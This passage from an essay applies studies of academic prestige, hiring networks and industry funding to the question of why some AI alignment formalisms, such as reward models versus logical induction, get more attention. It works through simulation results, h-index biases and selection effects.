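Hiring had a clear effect on every topic except deep learning. Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning may have been so popular, or so good, that existing professors took it up anyway, although gaps in the data could also explain the result. If this pattern holds generally, a theory that takes years to learn depends more on trained people moving between institutions than a method does when anyone can learn it from a paper and some code. Infra-Bayesianism is much more like mechanism design in this respect, while reward models are more like deep learning.

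Morgan and colleagues then simulated how ideas would spread through the hiring network. A department that adopts an idea gets one try at passing it on through each of its graduates who teaches elsewhere, and each try succeeds with probability $p$. A better idea has a higher $p$. At $p=0.1$, a department with one graduate at another university has a 10% chance of spreading the idea there, and a department with five graduates there has a 41% chance.

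The simulations gave a rough exchange rate between quality and prestige. Let $d$ be 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Two ideas spread about equally far if they have the same value of

$$p^*=\frac{p}{-\ln(1-d)}.$$

The denominator is 0.105 for the top tenth of departments and 0.693 for the fifth, so an idea from the fifth tenth needs a $p$ about 6.6 times as high to do as well. For example, an idea with $p=0.05$ from the top tenth does as well as one with $p=0.33$ from the fifth. An idea from the ninth tenth would need $p=1.09$ to match it, which is impossible because $p$ is a probability. Prestige mattered most for weak ideas, while strong ones spread widely from almost anywhere except the bottom of the ranking.

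The simulation assumes that good ideas are equally likely to arise at every university. If prestigious departments have better ideas, part of their real-life influence comes from merit. The simulation also assumes that people judge an idea regardless of where it came from, which the peer review experiments contradict. Letting ideas occasionally jump to departments outside a university's hiring network helped the least prestigious departments only modestly.

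### Industry money in AI

The evidence about company money is much weaker, because nobody assigned the money at random. In Gnewuch and Ruas's study of 49,811 AI papers, 12% of the company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

Those percentages exaggerate the gap. They match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which is 570 out of 4,801 for company-funded papers, 893 out of 25,190 for papers with other funding, and 380 out of 19,820 for unfunded papers. A group's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of its papers have at least $h$ citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, compared with 893 for a paper with other funding.

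This measure also favours small groups. Suppose that in both funded groups, the share of papers with at least $c$ citations is $k/c$, with the same $k$. A group of $N$ papers then has an h-index of $\sqrt{kN}$, and its percentage is

$$\frac{h}{N}=\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}.$$

The company-funded group would score about 2.3 times as high as the other funded group simply because it is smaller, but the actual ratio is 3.3. Median citation counts aren't skewed by group size in this way, and the company-funded papers' median is still about twice as high.

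Selection alone could produce such a gap, even with a perfect measure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers will be highly cited whoever funds them. A company whose staff are fairly good at spotting promising work funds 100 of the papers, including 12 of those 50. Of the papers it funds, 12% are highly cited, compared with about 4% of the rest (38 of 900), even though its money had no effect.

Companies may also choose researchers who are already well connected, or topics that are about to become popular. Gnewuch and Ruas mention that companies recruit people with established citation networks, and that papers introducing widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch library, attract many citations.

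The sample also misses much of the backing that matters for alignment. Its data on funders come from the acknowledgements in papers, which may not mention the salaries a laboratory pays its own staff. It leaves out NeurIPS because the database did not include it, and its conference papers exclude work that companies release only on their own websites.

Azoulay's design could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could take papers written before a company first funded their authors, match them with similar papers, and see whether citations rise after the funding begins. The money cannot improve a finished paper, so a rise would suggest that the sponsor's name or publicity drew attention to it. The same method could test whether Open Philanthropy's larger grants brought MIRI's older papers more readers.

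### What carries over to alignment

Much alignment research first appears on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Readers there can usually see a post's author and vote count, much like the reviewers who knew the authors' names and the listeners who could see the download counts. Prestige probably affects which posts they read at least as much as it affects conference reviewers, who have to read what they are assigned. But forum readers can object in public, often within hours, and a well-known author's mistake may attract more objections than an unknown author's.

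Theoretical work is probably especially sensitive to status. Agent foundations deals with new topics, combines several fields and often appears outside established journals, conditions under which Azoulay and colleagues found larger effects of status. It is also hard to test. A reader who can't judge a proof about logical induction may look at who recommends it, whereas an engineer can train a reward model and see what happens.

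A good proposal is also more likely to find support when there are more funders. If each funder has a 50% chance of recognising a good proposal and eight judge it independently, the chance that at least one will support it is over 99%. With two funders the chance is 75%, and if both consult the same advisers it may be little better than 50%. A rejected NeurIPS paper can go to another conference a few months later, and Cortes and Lawrence found that at least a third of the 2014 rejections later appeared at other venues. A small group that needs funding for several salaries has fewer places to apply, so chance and the taste of a few individuals probably affect alignment theory more than they affect biomedicine.

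It is harder to say whether effects of this size could explain the differences between formalisms. In the peer review experiments, a famous name or employer multiplied the odds of success by roughly 1.6 to 3, but papers on RLHF and related methods outnumber those on logical induction by a much larger factor. However, advantages can accumulate. If a sponsor doubles a formalism's chances at each of four stages, such as publication, attention, hiring and the next grant, the overall advantage is 16-fold. Success accumulated like this in the music market, but the citation boost found by Azoulay and colleagues peaked in the first year and then slowly shrank. The peer review experiments followed only a single decision, so they can't show which pattern is more common in research.

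The studies are least informative about work inside companies. OpenAI did not need outside reviewers' approval to choose between iterated amplification and reward models, and citations had little effect on whether the method it chose improved its products. A senior employee's reputation may still decide which method gets engineers and computing power for a first trial, but none of these experiments measured that.
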